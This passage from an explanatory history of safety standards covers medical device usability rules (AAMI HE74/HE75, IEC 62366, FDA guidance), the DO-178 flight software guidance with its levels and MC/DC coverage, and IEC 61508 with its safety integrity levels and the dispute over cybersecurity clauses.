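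A process probably also applies across countries more easily than design advice does. Body sizes differ between countries, and so do users' reactions to the same device, as Hasler pointed out, but testing a device with the people who will use it makes sense anywhere. The supplement, IEC 60601-1-6, led to IEC 62366 in 2008. The new standard included nearly all of HE74 as an annex, but left out the part explaining how the process related to FDA rules. AAMI then adopted IEC 62366 in place of HE74, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

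The design half remained an American standard and took much longer. In 2001 Weinger expected to publish it as a website, but it came out in 2009 as HE75, a large reference work with chapters on subjects such as alarms, connectors, packaging and home care (AAMI 2009). The second edition came out on 18 November 2025 and has more than 500 pages. It adds sections on networked devices and on products that combine a drug with a device, such as auto-injectors, according to *How the New ANSI/AAMI HE75 Updates Impact Your Medical Device Design* by HHF, a consultancy whose managing director co-chairs the committee.

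### Who sat on the committee

FDA staff sat on the committee throughout. Carstensen was a full member in 1993 and 2001, two FDA colleagues were alternates in 1993, and Sawyer was an alternate in 2001. Both documents include a note that the staff's participation does not constitute government endorsement.

Weinger described the membership as almost equal numbers of industry representatives, clinicians and others. The 2001 list roughly matches that description. Of its 27 members, seven worked for manufacturers and seven were physicians, while most of the others were human factors consultants, academics or government employees. Nobody on the list is identified as a nurse or a patient representative, although nurses and patients operate many of the devices. Similarly, no one on the ASME boiler committee represented the men who tended boilers.

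HFES members helped shape these documents, although the society did not issue them. Wiklund sat on the committee in 1993 as the society's official liaison. The society's 1990 meeting included a panel on the guidelines, and Carstensen presented the IEC project at its August 2000 meeting, according to the FDA's *Global Challenges in Human Factors and Medical Systems Mini-symposia Presentations*. He gave the keynote address at the 2008 meeting.

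Carstensen was therefore an FDA team leader, an AAMI committee member and the head of the IEC group at the same time, which made it easy to keep the documents consistent. He told Swain that the FDA learned a lot from the committee and that the committee learned from the FDA what a manufacturer had to do to satisfy the agency. The overlap with the IEC group now has a formal basis, since AAMI's *Human Factors Engineering Committee* page describes the committee's role as providing input to the IEC's usability group. The arrangement depended heavily on a few people. The FDA's human factors staff fell from seven to three in about five years, and then to two when Carstensen retired in 2008.

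### How the FDA made the process an obligation

The FDA finished a study of recalls around 1990. Sawyer said that about 44 per cent of the recalls were due to design problems, and the agency used the finding to get design into the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. He recalled that the device centre had to fight hard to include the word "design". The Act was the legal basis for the design controls that the FDA added to its manufacturing rules in 1996.

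The design controls do not mention human factors, but Molly Story of the FDA said in *FDA Initiatives on Human Factors and Usability for Medical Devices* (2011) that they imply it. They require a manufacturer's design requirements to address "the needs of the user and patient" and its validation to include tests under actual or simulated conditions of use. In HE74, the AAMI committee spelled out the connection in an annex that matches each stage of the rule to human factors work. For example, reports on user research serve as evidence for the design requirements, and a usability test serves as evidence for validation.

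The FDA gave its own advice in an introductory guide, *Do It By Design*, whose contributors included Carstensen and Marilyn Sue Bogner, both from the AAMI committee. In July 2000 it issued guidance on making human factors part of risk management. Carstensen described the FDA's guidance of this period as compatible with HE74 but more specific to the agency's needs. He expected manufacturers to pay more attention to HE74 once it was on the FDA's list of recognised standards. HE74 was on the list by 2008, when he predicted that IEC 62366 would soon take its place.

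Enforcement was weak for years. In 2001 Carstensen admitted that a company that ignored the rule was unlikely to be caught, because the FDA had too few inspectors and many reviewers knew little about human factors. Managers had also let companies deal with a danger by warning about it in the manual. His example was an Alaris infusion pump whose keys could stick, which could give a patient too much of a drug. The FDA eventually made the company address the problem, but Carstensen thought it could not have done so ten years earlier, because the manual mentioned the problem.

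The FDA gained more leverage once it began to look at human factors before a device went on sale. In late 2007, its human factors team moved to the office that reviews new devices. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommended that companies submit human factors data for any device where user mistakes could cause serious harm. The guidance is not binding, but a company that needs the FDA's permission to sell a device has a strong reason to follow it.

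About thirty years after the design controls, the binding rule now expressly requires attention to usability. The FDA's current Quality Management System Regulation incorporates ISO 13485 by reference, and that standard requires a manufacturer's design inputs to include usability requirements. FDA staff explained this in a July 2026 public meeting on the agency's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026).

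### The process, applied to one infusion pump alarm

The steps below follow the FDA's 2016 guidance. HE74 has a good example to apply them to. When air got into one infusion pump's line, the screen showed "Open Door-Reset". Users responded by repeatedly opening the door and pressing the reset key without clearing the air.

The manufacturer first describes who will use the pump, where they will use it, and what they will see, hear and touch. Users of a hospital pump include experienced intensive care nurses and temporary staff who have never seen the model. The room may be noisy or dim and may contain several kinds of pump. The user interface includes the alarm, messages, door and keys, as well as the instructions and training.

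To identify hazards from use, the manufacturer breaks the response to the alarm into steps: notice the alarm, read the message, stop the flow, remove the air and restart. It then uses analysis and complaints about earlier pumps to work out how each step could go wrong. Here the nurse may press reset while air is still in the line. The air could reach the patient, or repeated alarms could interrupt a drug that the patient needs continuously.

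A task is critical if doing it wrong, or not doing it, could cause serious harm. Engineers usually define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. For use errors, the FDA relies on severity because likelihood is very hard to estimate and many errors are discovered only when people try the device. Clearing the air is therefore critical even if the manufacturer believes almost no nurse would fail to do it.

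A formative test is a trial during development to find problems while they are still easy to fix. A few nurses might use a prototype in a mock hospital room while the designers trigger the alarm. If several nurses open the door and press reset, the designers could change the message so that it says air was detected and tells the nurse to clear it. They might also disable the reset key until the sensor no longer detects air. The FDA prefers changes like these to extra warnings or training, because a label may not be within reach and people forget what they learned. The designers then test again, since a new message or lock can create new errors.

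In the final validation test, people who represent the real users try the finished design in realistic conditions, after the same training that real users would get. HHF reports that HE75:2025 recommends waiting at least an hour between the training and the test, so that participants have time to forget some of what they learned. The nurses carry out the whole job, including non-critical steps such as switching the pump on, because in real use the alarm would interrupt them in the middle of other work. Observers record mistakes and ask the participants what led to them. If a nurse still resets the pump without clearing the air, the manufacturer must either redesign the pump or argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The FDA accepted in its 2022 draft guidance that removing every such risk may be neither necessary nor practical.

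### What manufacturers objected to

Cost was an early worry, and the committee made HE74 flexible partly to address it. It also advised matching the effort to the time available. An engineer who needs an answer in 30 seconds should get a best guess, one with two days can test a mock-up, and one with two weeks can test a prototype. Carstensen argued that each dollar spent on human factors work adds three to ten dollars to profit, but he did not name a study. By the time the interview appeared, he had joined Wiklund's consultancy, which sells this work.

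Hasler's experience is better evidence that companies can benefit. When Alaris asked its customers in the early 1990s what they wanted from an infusion system, they put ease of use first. That early interest did not prevent the sticking keys. Weinger noted, however, that a hospital short of money might not buy the better-designed device if it cost more, even when its clinicians wanted it.

Hasler described a company that wants to change one small feature of a pump it has sold for 20 years. Once it examines the user interface, it may find that other parts fall short of the current standard and end up fully redesigning a product it had no plans to develop further. Wiklund replied that a cautious company would at least run a usability test on the change, partly because ignoring a published standard could count against it in court. For new products, Carstensen said a company should involve human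 factors specialists from the start, because problems are expensive to fix late in development and even more expensive after a recall.

Sample size is a harder problem, because usability tests are small. The AAMI committee acknowledged in HE74 that these tests may miss unlikely errors, and in 2009 it gave HE75 an annex on the statistics. If a fraction *p* of users would make a certain mistake, the chance that none of *n* participants makes it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A test with 15 nurses has about a 4 per cent chance of missing a mistake that one nurse in five would make, and about an 86 per cent chance of missing a mistake that one in a hundred would make. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the rarer mistake at least once, the manufacturer would need about 300 nurses.

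Few manufacturers would pay for a test large enough to reliably catch a mistake that one nurse in a hundred makes, yet that mistake could happen often on a widely used pump. The committee replied, sensibly, that companies must also analyse risks and not rely on tests alone. Even so, passing a validation test is good evidence against common errors but only weak evidence against rare ones.

The longest dispute has been about which devices need test data. The FDA's June 2011 draft guidance drew more than 600 comments, and Story promised that the final version would be much more specific on this point, according to Citeline's *FDA To Clarify Scope Of Devices Covered By Human Factors Guidance*. When the FDA issued the final version in 2016, it also published a draft list of the device types that most needed review.

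In December 2022 a new FDA draft guidance replaced the list with a general test based on critical tasks. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association and others criticized the idea because it would greatly increase the number of human factors studies (McCarty, 2023). The term "critical task" was already in the 2016 guidance, but the new draft would have called for validation data on any new device with a critical task, and on any modified device whose changes affected such a task.

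The FDA made some concessions in the final version, which it published on 29 May 2026 and began to apply on 1 August. A critical task no longer leads automatically to a request for test data. The manufacturer may also consider how safely people have used similar interfaces, how complex the interface is, and whether existing safeguards are adequate. At the July meeting, FDA staff gave the example of an implanted infusion pump. If the manufacturer enlarges the reservoir but does not change the programming, a written explanation is enough. If it replaces the old monochrome programming screen with a touchscreen, it must submit a new validation test, because the interface is complex and has a history of errors.

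Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, doubts that the guidance will reduce the burden much. She advises device companies on regulation, and in her experience reviewers expect to see human factors results and will probably ask for them anyway. The FDA has also built the categories into its electronic application form, so the subject now comes up in every review. At the July meeting, FDA staff declined to define a complex interface, saying that complexity depends on the user and the setting. They also said that the new categories determine only what a company submits. The company must still meet the quality rule's usability requirements, even if the FDA never asks to see the results.

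The FDA and the standards committees now use more similar terms. On 3 August 2026 the agency revised its 2016 guidance for the first time, mainly to align its definitions with current standards, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026). The AAMI committee had already rewritten the parts of HE75 on use error and usability testing to match the FDA's guidance.

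## How did guidance on flight software become the usual route to certification?

Nobody can sell an airliner until a regulator has certified it, including the software that helps fly it, control its engines and run its displays. Nearly every developer seeks approval for its software by following DO-178, a document from RTCA. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes the same text as ED-12. DO-178 describes a process and leaves the design to the manufacturer, as the AAMI committee did with medical devices. The working group chose this approach because its members had no way to measure how likely a program was to contain a dangerous mistake.

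### Why the guidance asks about process

Engineers can run many copies of a valve or a circuit until some break, then use the failure rate in a safety calculation for the whole aircraft. The FAA expects catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which engineers take to mean about one per billion flight hours. This method does not work for software, which does not wear out. A mistake in the code is present in every copy from the first day and can do harm whenever the aircraft meets the conditions that trigger it. Testers also could not show directly that a program meets the target, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

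The third edition of RTCA's *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992) concluded that nobody could place enough confidence in statistical estimates of the errors left in a tested program. It also warned that developing software to one of its levels of rigour "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Safety analysts therefore cannot use a failure rate for software in their calculations as they would for a valve. Instead, the developer has to show how its engineers specified, wrote and checked the program.

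### Four editions in thirty years

RTCA set up its first committee on flight software, SC-145, in May 1980. By that October, EUROCAE's working group already had a document on software practice ready to publish, but EUROCAE held it back so that the two groups could write a common one. RTCA published DO-178 in January 1982, and EUROCAE soon followed with ED-12. If EUROCAE had published first, manufacturers might have faced different guidance on each side of the Atlantic, much as boiler makers had faced different rules in each state.

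A second committee revised the text based on experience, and DO-178A came out in 1985. Four years later the FAA formally asked for another revision, because software technology had advanced in ways the committee had not foreseen and people interpreted some crucial passages differently. RTCA first asked a small group from the FAA, the airlines, business aviation and the pilots' union whether a revision was worth doing. They agreed it was, and RTCA set up SC-167 that autumn. Working with the Europeans in five joint groups, SC-167 completely rewrote the document. DO-178B, dated 1 December 1992, introduced the present five software levels.

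The next revision, DO-178C, took longer and changed less. RTCA and EUROCAE approved a new joint committee in December 2004. Its members thought DO-178B already struck the right balance between a developer's effort and the resulting confidence in the software, so they set out to update it "without raising the bar", according to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012). DO-178C appeared in December 2011. According to Aerospace Innovations' *Making DO with Safety Standards*, the committee put most of the new guidance into companion documents. Three of these cover techniques: generating software from models, object-oriented programming, and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program has certain properties. Another covers the tools that developers use. This let the committee address new techniques without reopening the core text. *Software and AEH Updates*, a set of FAA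 slides, describes DO-178B and DO-178C as similar in format and content, and the first two editions as significantly different.

### From a failure to a software level

Safety engineers first ask what would happen to the aircraft if a function stopped working or did the wrong thing, and classify the effect by severity. That classification sets the software level, which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet. The figures below are for DO-178B.

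| Level | Worst effect of a software error | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 66 | 25 | Statement, decision and modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, an overstretched crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 65 | 14 | Statement and decision |
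| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew, possibly with injuries | 57 | 2 | Statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, or some inconvenience | 28 | 2 | None |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | None |

Independence means that someone other than the developer of an item checks it, though a suitable tool may do the checking. Level A has only one more objective than Level B, but nearly twice as many of its objectives require independent checks.

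Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after landing to press the aircraft onto its wheels. If they extended in flight, the result could be catastrophic, so their control software might be classed as Level A. In that case, the developer first writes plans and agrees them with the regulator. Its engineers then turn the system requirements into software requirements, and refine these until a programmer can write code directly from them. They record the links at each stage so that a reviewer can trace a piece of code back to the reason for it. Safety engineers must review any added requirement that does not come from a higher one.

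Testers then write tests from the requirements, including tests with invalid inputs, and only afterward measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test reached may mean that a test or requirement is missing, or it may be code that nobody asked for, which the developer should remove.

A manufacturer can also reduce the work by changing the design. It might add a separate monitor that blocks the spoilers in flight. The monitor would then be Level A, while the software it monitors could drop to the level that matches a simple loss of the spoilers. The manufacturer can also have two teams write the same function separately, in the hope that they will not make the same mistake. The committee was cautious about this approach because engineers usually cannot measure how different the two versions are. It treated a second version mainly as an addition to the normal checks.

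### One decision, three kinds of coverage

Suppose, in a simplified case, that the spoilers should extend if the pilot has armed them and the wheels are either carrying weight or spinning. This is one decision with three conditions.

**Statement coverage** requires the tests to run every statement in the program at least once. One test with all three conditions true is enough here, because it makes the program run the instruction that extends the spoilers.

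**Decision coverage** also requires every decision to come out both true and false. Adding a test in which all three conditions are false achieves this. But the program would still pass both tests if the programmer had made the serious mistake of typing "and" instead of "or", so that the spoilers needed both weight and spinning wheels.

**Modified condition/decision coverage**, or MC/DC, requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. Four tests are enough:

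| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers should extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, tests 1 and 3 only in whether there is weight on the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether the wheels are spinning. The programmer's slip would now show up, because the spoilers would stay down in tests 1 and 4. A decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2^*n*. With ten conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests, and trying every combination takes 1,024.

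However, full coverage doesn't show that the code includes every required condition. If the programmer had left out the wheel-speed condition, the code would contain only two conditions, and three tests could achieve full MC/DC without revealing the omission. A test written from the requirement, with the wheels spinning but not yet carrying weight, would catch it. This is why the committee based testing on requirements and used coverage as a supplement. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors MC/DC finds in practice.

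### Who was in the room

The membership list in DO-178B has about 270 names. Twenty-five are from the FAA, more than from any company (Boeing and Honeywell had about 17 each), and eleven are from the British, French, German, Dutch and Canadian aviation authorities. Most of the rest worked for makers of aircraft, engines and electronics. The academics included Nancy Leveson and Bev Littlewood, both well known for research on software safety and reliability. One member came from the Airline Pilots Association, so the people who operate the equipment were represented, which they had not been on the boiler committee.

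Regulators also did much of the organising. Roger Seeman of Boeing chaired the American side, with Michael DeWalt of the FAA as secretary. Daniel Hawkes of the UK's Civil Aviation Authority chaired the European side. DeWalt was also an officer of the group on system issues, a second FAA official helped run the group on verification, and a third was in the editorial group, along with an official from the French authority.

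RTCA's findings were only recommendations until an agency adopted them, but the FAA was unlikely to reject this revision, because it had asked for the work and its staff had spent three years helping to write the text. The arrangement resembles Carstensen's overlapping roles at the FDA and AAMI, but it was much larger and did not depend on one person. It also meant that the officials best placed to find fault with the text had helped to write it.

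### How an optional method became the usual one

The committee avoided the words "shall" and "must", because no law required anyone to follow its guidelines and a developer might have another method. The FAA takes the same position in its Advisory Circular 20-115 series, which Wikipedia's *AC 20-115* dates to 1982. The current version, FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. But a developer who chooses this route has to follow the circular in all applicable respects, and should meet every objective for the software's level.

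EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, recognised DO-178B in November 2003. Its current rules, in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, also allow alternatives if they provide equivalent software safety and EASA approves them.

Few developers have much reason to try another method. Steve DiCamillo of LDRA, which sells software testing tools, told Aerospace Innovations that developing one and proving that it works could be prohibitively expensive. A developer who follows DO-178C knows in advance what evidence to provide, and can use much the same evidence in Europe and the United States. Winning approval for a new method also takes time, and delaying an aircraft's entry into service is expensive.

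The FAA has also protected companies' existing investment in the DO-178 series. A developer may use its DO-178B processes for new software if they have no known deficiencies and have not changed significantly, and if it has already used them on a certified product at the same level or higher. It may not then claim to have satisfied DO-178C. The FAA accepts software developed to Level 2 of the 1985 edition, which had three numbered levels, wherever a new installation calls for Level B, C or D. Companies therefore have a reason to stay with the DO-178 series, since leaving it means starting again.

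### What the objectives leave unexplained

An important criticism of the series is that it gives no explicit argument linking its objectives to safety. DO-178B lists objectives, activities that would meet them and the evidence a developer should keep, but it doesn't explain why that evidence shows the software is safe enough. For example, its tables require MC/DC for Level A software but not for Level B, without showing how much risk the extra tests remove. This matters most to developers who want to use a better technique, because it is hard to show that the technique is equivalent to the objective it replaces when nobody has written down what that objective contributes.

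Supporters can reply that part of the argument concerns the work of safety engineers, who decide what the software has to do for the aircraft to be safe. The DO-178 evidence then shows that the program does it, without unwanted extras. The committee expressly left the safety assessment of the whole system outside its scope. But software can meet a bad requirement perfectly. Olivier Charrier of Wind River, which makes operating systems for aircraft, names wrong requirements and integration problems as the two main ways software comes to allow accidents. In 1992 another international committee was also still writing the companion guidance on systems.

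Benjamin Brosgol of AdaCore, which sells programming tools to this industry, concedes that following the guidelines can lead to work that does not directly serve safety. But he defends the series by arguing that the process gives engineers repeated chances to catch a defect, and that investigators have traced very few aviation incidents to software certified under DO-178. That is a good reason to keep the process as a whole, but much weaker evidence for any single objective, because aircraft also have backup systems and trained crews, and developers at a given level normally meet all the objectives together.

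### Who looks after it now

A joint committee, RTCA SC-240/EUROCAE WG-117, has maintained the series since 2020. The committee writes new documents and answers questions about the existing ones, according to RTCA's *SC-240, Aviation Software Standards*. It has absorbed the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), whose user group shared lessons and wrote short papers on particular topics.

The committee grew out of concerns among drone developers, who had found parts of DO-178C hard to apply. EUROCAE (2020) announced two new standards, one for low-risk uses such as drones and light aircraft, and the other on off-the-shelf software, open-source software and service history. RTCA expected both by the third quarter of 2021. By June 2024, the committee's plans in RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2024) no longer included the low-risk standard. The other standard had become a supplement planned in two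 stages, first for Levels C and D and later for A and B. In June 2026, FAA (2026) still listed the supplement, DO-395, as work in progress, with a new version of its own circular to follow.

Guidance of this kind is hard to apply to ready-made software, because the buyer often has no records of how it was developed. One substitute is service history, meaning evidence that the software has already run for a long time without trouble. The members did not fully agree on how much service history should count, so they planned a report on their disagreements and the information that might settle them.

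RTCA has told the committee that its new documents should not force changes on projects that are finished or under way. The next round of updates is also modest. According to RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025), the committee's list of requested changes covers the documents on tools, model-based development and supporting information, but not DO-178C itself. RTCA has begun holding workshops on AI, and SAE has a joint group with EUROCAE on machine learning in aircraft. RTCA and SAE intend to avoid overlap.

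At the same meeting, in December 2025, a member from Garmin asked what regulators thought about using off-the-shelf software at Levels A and B. Brenda Ocker of the FAA replied that the agency wanted to see the finished document and how industry used it before deciding.

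## How did informal groups of engineers shape software safety standards outside aviation?

Every airliner needs a certificate, so the FAA had a reason to ask a single committee for guidance on flight software. In the 1970s and 1980s, computers began to control chemical plants, machine tools and cars, but no single regulator certified their software. Three groups of engineers, all with British members, filled part of the gap: a European workshop on industrial computers that dates from 1974, a club for safety engineers that started in 1991, and a motor industry group that published its first guidelines in 1994. The European workshop and Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), both contributed to IEC 61508, the main international standard on functional safety. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly.

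### From a workshop and a booklet to IEC 61508

The European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems (EWICS) dates its safety committee, Technical Committee 7, to a meeting in Stuttgart on 21 June 1974, according to UIA's *European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems (EWICS)*. The committee began writing guidelines in the late 1970s and started SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, in 1979. *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) calls the committee a "pre-standardisation working group". Its members came from several industries and recorded what they considered good practice, which official bodies could then turn into standards. Felix Redmill edited the guidelines as *Dependability of critical computer systems*, and Peter Bishop edited a further volume on techniques in 1990.

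As a regulator, HSE issued a small booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*, in 1981 and fuller guidelines on programmable electronic systems, meaning any control or protection equipment with a computer in it, in 1987. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) reports that when companies first brought in such equipment, they planned the change badly, specified too little about safety, and kept documents that did not match the plant they had built.

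In 1985 the IEC set up a task group to judge whether an international safety standard was feasible. Its chairman, Ron Bell, who at one time headed HSE's electrical and control systems group, went on to chair one of the two working groups that wrote IEC 61508. Brazendale (1995), an HSE official, says in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* that responses to the 1987 guidelines showed a demand for a general standard and led to the IEC's work, although the task group already existed by then. Drafts circulated in the early 1990s, and the IEC published the first part in December 1998 (IEC, 1998).

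Bloomfield and Bishop credit EWICS with much of the result. They write that IEC 880, a 1986 standard for nuclear plant software, incorporated EWICS guidance, and that the software techniques in IEC 61508 were "essentially just an extension and internationalisation" of the 1990 book. Bishop edited that book, so they are partly describing their own influence.

The text of IEC 61508 shows that its working group used the EWICS book as one of several sources. Part 7, which India reissued as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), lists the book as one of four general references on software techniques. It also cites the book for expanded functional testing, which means trying a system with rare or unspecified inputs. Many of the other techniques have their own references to textbooks and journal articles.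 The link between EWICS and IEC 880 is harder to check. EWICS published its books after 1986, so the nuclear committee would have had to rely on earlier papers or on members who belonged to both groups.

HSE's role is better documented, but HSE was not the only source. The 61508 Association's *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world* (2024) also credits British and American industry guidelines from 1989, 1992 and 1995. Brazendale notes that the hardware part resembled a German draft standard. Participants wrote much of the history, and Bell describes his own, *Safety critical systems* (2017), as a personal account.

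An HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems helps explain the shape of the standard. HSE staff found that in 60 per cent of the incidents the failure was built in before anyone used the system. Brazendale warned that the sample was too small for statistical conclusions, but he thought other research pointed the same way, especially on mistakes in specifications, which testing at the end will not reveal.

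IEC 61508 covers a system from its first concept until its owner takes it out of service. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, describes the standard's 16 steps in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (2008). At step three, before they have designed the system in detail, engineers look for ways it could go dangerously wrong. At step four they write safety requirements to address these dangers, and at step five they decide which part of the system must meet each requirement.

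### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) expresses how dependable a safety function must be. For a function that acts only in an emergency, such as a shutdown system, the levels correspond to the chance that it fails when needed.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
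| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a chemical company has a heated vessel that will explode if its control system fails and leaves the heater on. The company first needs to know how often this will happen. The 1995 draft did not let designers assume a rate below 0.1 failures a year, or one every ten years, unless they had developed the control system under the standard itself, so the company uses 0.1.

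It then decides how often it could tolerate an explosion. The standard gives no figure, because that is a legal question. Suppose the answer is once in 50,000 years, or 0.00002 a year. The company plans to fit a trip, a separate device that measures the temperature and cuts off the heater. If *P* is the chance that the trip fails when needed, then

0.1 × *P* = 0.00002, so *P* = 0.0002.

The trip may fail no more than once in 5,000 demands, which makes it SIL 3.

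The company could instead add a relief valve that opens under pressure and fails one time in 100. An explosion now requires the control system, the valve and the trip all to fail:

0.1 × 0.01 × *P* = 0.00002, so *P* = 0.02.

The trip is now allowed to fail once in 50 demands, so SIL 1 is enough. ProcessOnline's *How functional safety helps to save lives* depicts such layers as rings around a plant, with each ring having less to do as more are added.

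The multiplication is valid only if no single cause can disable several layers at once. The draft therefore let designers combine different kinds of equipment only if each generally measured something different and acted on something different. The example meets this rule because the trip responds to temperature and cuts the heat, while the valve responds to pressure and vents the vessel. Two temperature trips that shared a sensor would not meet it, because a fault in that sensor could disable both.

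The safety integrity level (SIL) determines how the company must build the trip. At SIL 1, the draft required regular checks for hidden faults in a microprocessor-based trip. At SIL 4, the trip had to keep working with two faults present.

Software is the weak point in this scheme. As with flight software, nobody had an accepted way to calculate how often a program would fail, so the working group ranked development techniques by level. A company that prefers another technique has to justify it in detail. Software for a SIL 3 trip is therefore developed with methods considered suitable for SIL 3, but nobody has measured its failure rate at one in 5,000.

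The DO-178B committee had refused to attach failure rates to its software levels, whereas IEC 61508 uses one scale for hardware and software, which makes it easier to confuse a software level with a failure rate. Tim Kelly of the University of York, in a paper in Redmill and Anderson's *Improvements in System Safety* (2008), objected that there is little evidence that the prescribed methods produce a particular level of integrity. Brazendale's paper also warned of "the numbers game".

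### How a voluntary standard gained force

British law requires companies to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. The law does not order them to follow IEC 61508, but according to Ladkin, HSE uses the standard to judge whether a company has met that test. In a later paper, *Duty of care and engineering functional-safety standards* (2019), he adds that since the late 1990s HSE has also used it to decide whether to take enforcement action after an accident.

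His evidence for this practice is thin. It consists of remarks that HSE officers made to him and other specialists, one of them on a mailing list whose archive he could no longer find. The claim is plausible, though, because HSE had led the drafting of the standard and knew it well. A company may use another method, and a court makes the final decision on what was reasonably practicable, but few managers would want to explain to an inspector after a death why they had ignored the standard.

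Inspectors' expectations can also make the standard hard to relax. The 61508 Association, whose members work in functional safety, reports that operators of hazardous plants find it very difficult to persuade a regulator that downgrading a protective device is an improvement, even when the original engineers specified more protection than the plant needed.

The IEC added to IEC 61508's authority by making it a "basic safety publication", which its other committees have to build on. Thirteen countries joined a group to adapt the standard for the process industries, with instructions to conform to the original. IEC (2022) also lists versions for machinery, nuclear plants and motor drives. European railways have EN 50128 for software, and carmakers have ISO 26262, which EEJournal describes as following on from IEC 61508. Where a sector version exists, it takes precedence, so many engineers apply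 IEC 61508's ideas through a document written by people from their own industry in terms they already use.

Buyers and test houses also spread IEC 61508. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a guide from the consultancy Gofore, notes that the standard is not harmonised under any EU directive, so following it does not give a manufacturer the presumption of legal compliance that some European standards do. Manufacturers still pay organisations such as Germany's TÜVs to assess components against it, because they can then sell the same component in several industries. According to the 61508 Association, some countries have made functional safety standards a legal requirement.

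### Ladkin and the missing word "shall"

The more a regulator relies on a standard, the more its exact wording matters. Ladkin's 2008 paper criticised the definitions in IEC 61508, which defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and tolerable risk by "the current values of society". Ladkin pointed out that German roads are safe by this definition, since Germans kept driving even though more than 5,000 people a year were then dying on the roads.

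His 2019 paper raised a more practical problem. Under the first edition, companies were to identify hazards arising from faults and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning misuse arising from common human behaviour. This definition hardly covers an attacker who spends months finding a flaw in a plant's computers. The 2010 edition therefore added "malevolent or unauthorised action". If a company finds such an attack reasonably foreseeable, it "should" analyse the threat. If it identifies a threat, it "should" also analyse vulnerabilities to specify security requirements.

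In IEC documents "should" is only a recommendation, while "shall" creates a requirement. Ladkin also noticed that these clauses did not require a company to write security requirements that addressed the threats, or to meet the requirements it wrote. A company could identify a way for hackers to cause an explosion, write a document about it and still satisfy the clauses without fixing anything. As he understands the law on duty of care, the company would be expected to act.

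The foreseeability test is also hard to apply. Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked centrifuges, was arguably not foreseeable in 2009. Afterwards, similar attacks were foreseeable, at least in general, but a small company with a few ordinary centrifuges could reasonably doubt that any government would attack it.

In 2018 Ladkin proposed a short amendment for the next edition. It would change each "should" to "shall", replace the undefined analyses with ones engineers already understand, and make companies address the vulnerabilities they find and meet the resulting requirements. A rival proposal would have removed deliberate attacks from the hazard analysis.

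Supporters of the rival proposal argued that safety and cybersecurity are different qualities of a system and belong in different documents. The IEC already had a series on the security of industrial control systems, IEC 62443. Ladkin suggests that organisational habits also played a part. Safety departments consist mostly of specialist engineers, while security departments have traditionally looked after fences, locks and guard dogs. Many companies are poorly equipped to make the two work together. He concedes that it makes some sense for a standard to allow for such constraints.

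Ladkin thinks the proposal would have removed guidance where safety and security affect each other, and left HSE unable to treat conformity as a sign that a company had met its full duty of care. When he raised that duty in a small group of specialists, the chair replied that "we are not concerned with the law here". Ladkin took this to mean that engineers should leave legal matters to company lawyers. That view is common on technical committees, but it is awkward for a document that inspectors use.

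Ladkin reduced his involvement in the revision of IEC 61508 from December 2019 because he was unhappy with its handling of the issue. When the first full draft of the third edition came out, he wrote in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022) that cybersecurity was "essentially completely left out", and blamed large companies for "manoeuvring" around questions of responsibility and liability.

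The final text is a compromise. A later draft, which BSI, the British standards body, published for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, required companies to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in their hazard analysis. It also called protective measures "essential" wherever an assessment had found a foreseeable threat, but put that sentence in the description of the document's scope.

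National bodies finished voting on the final text on 13 November 2026. The scope in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) keeps binding requirements on deliberate attacks in the hazard and risk analysis but includes none for later stages. It drops the sentence about essential measures and refers readers to IEC 62443 and other documents for the rest. The people who wanted to remove attacks from the hazard analysis therefore lost, but Ladkin also lost on his main point, because the duty to act on a threat lies outside IEC 61508.

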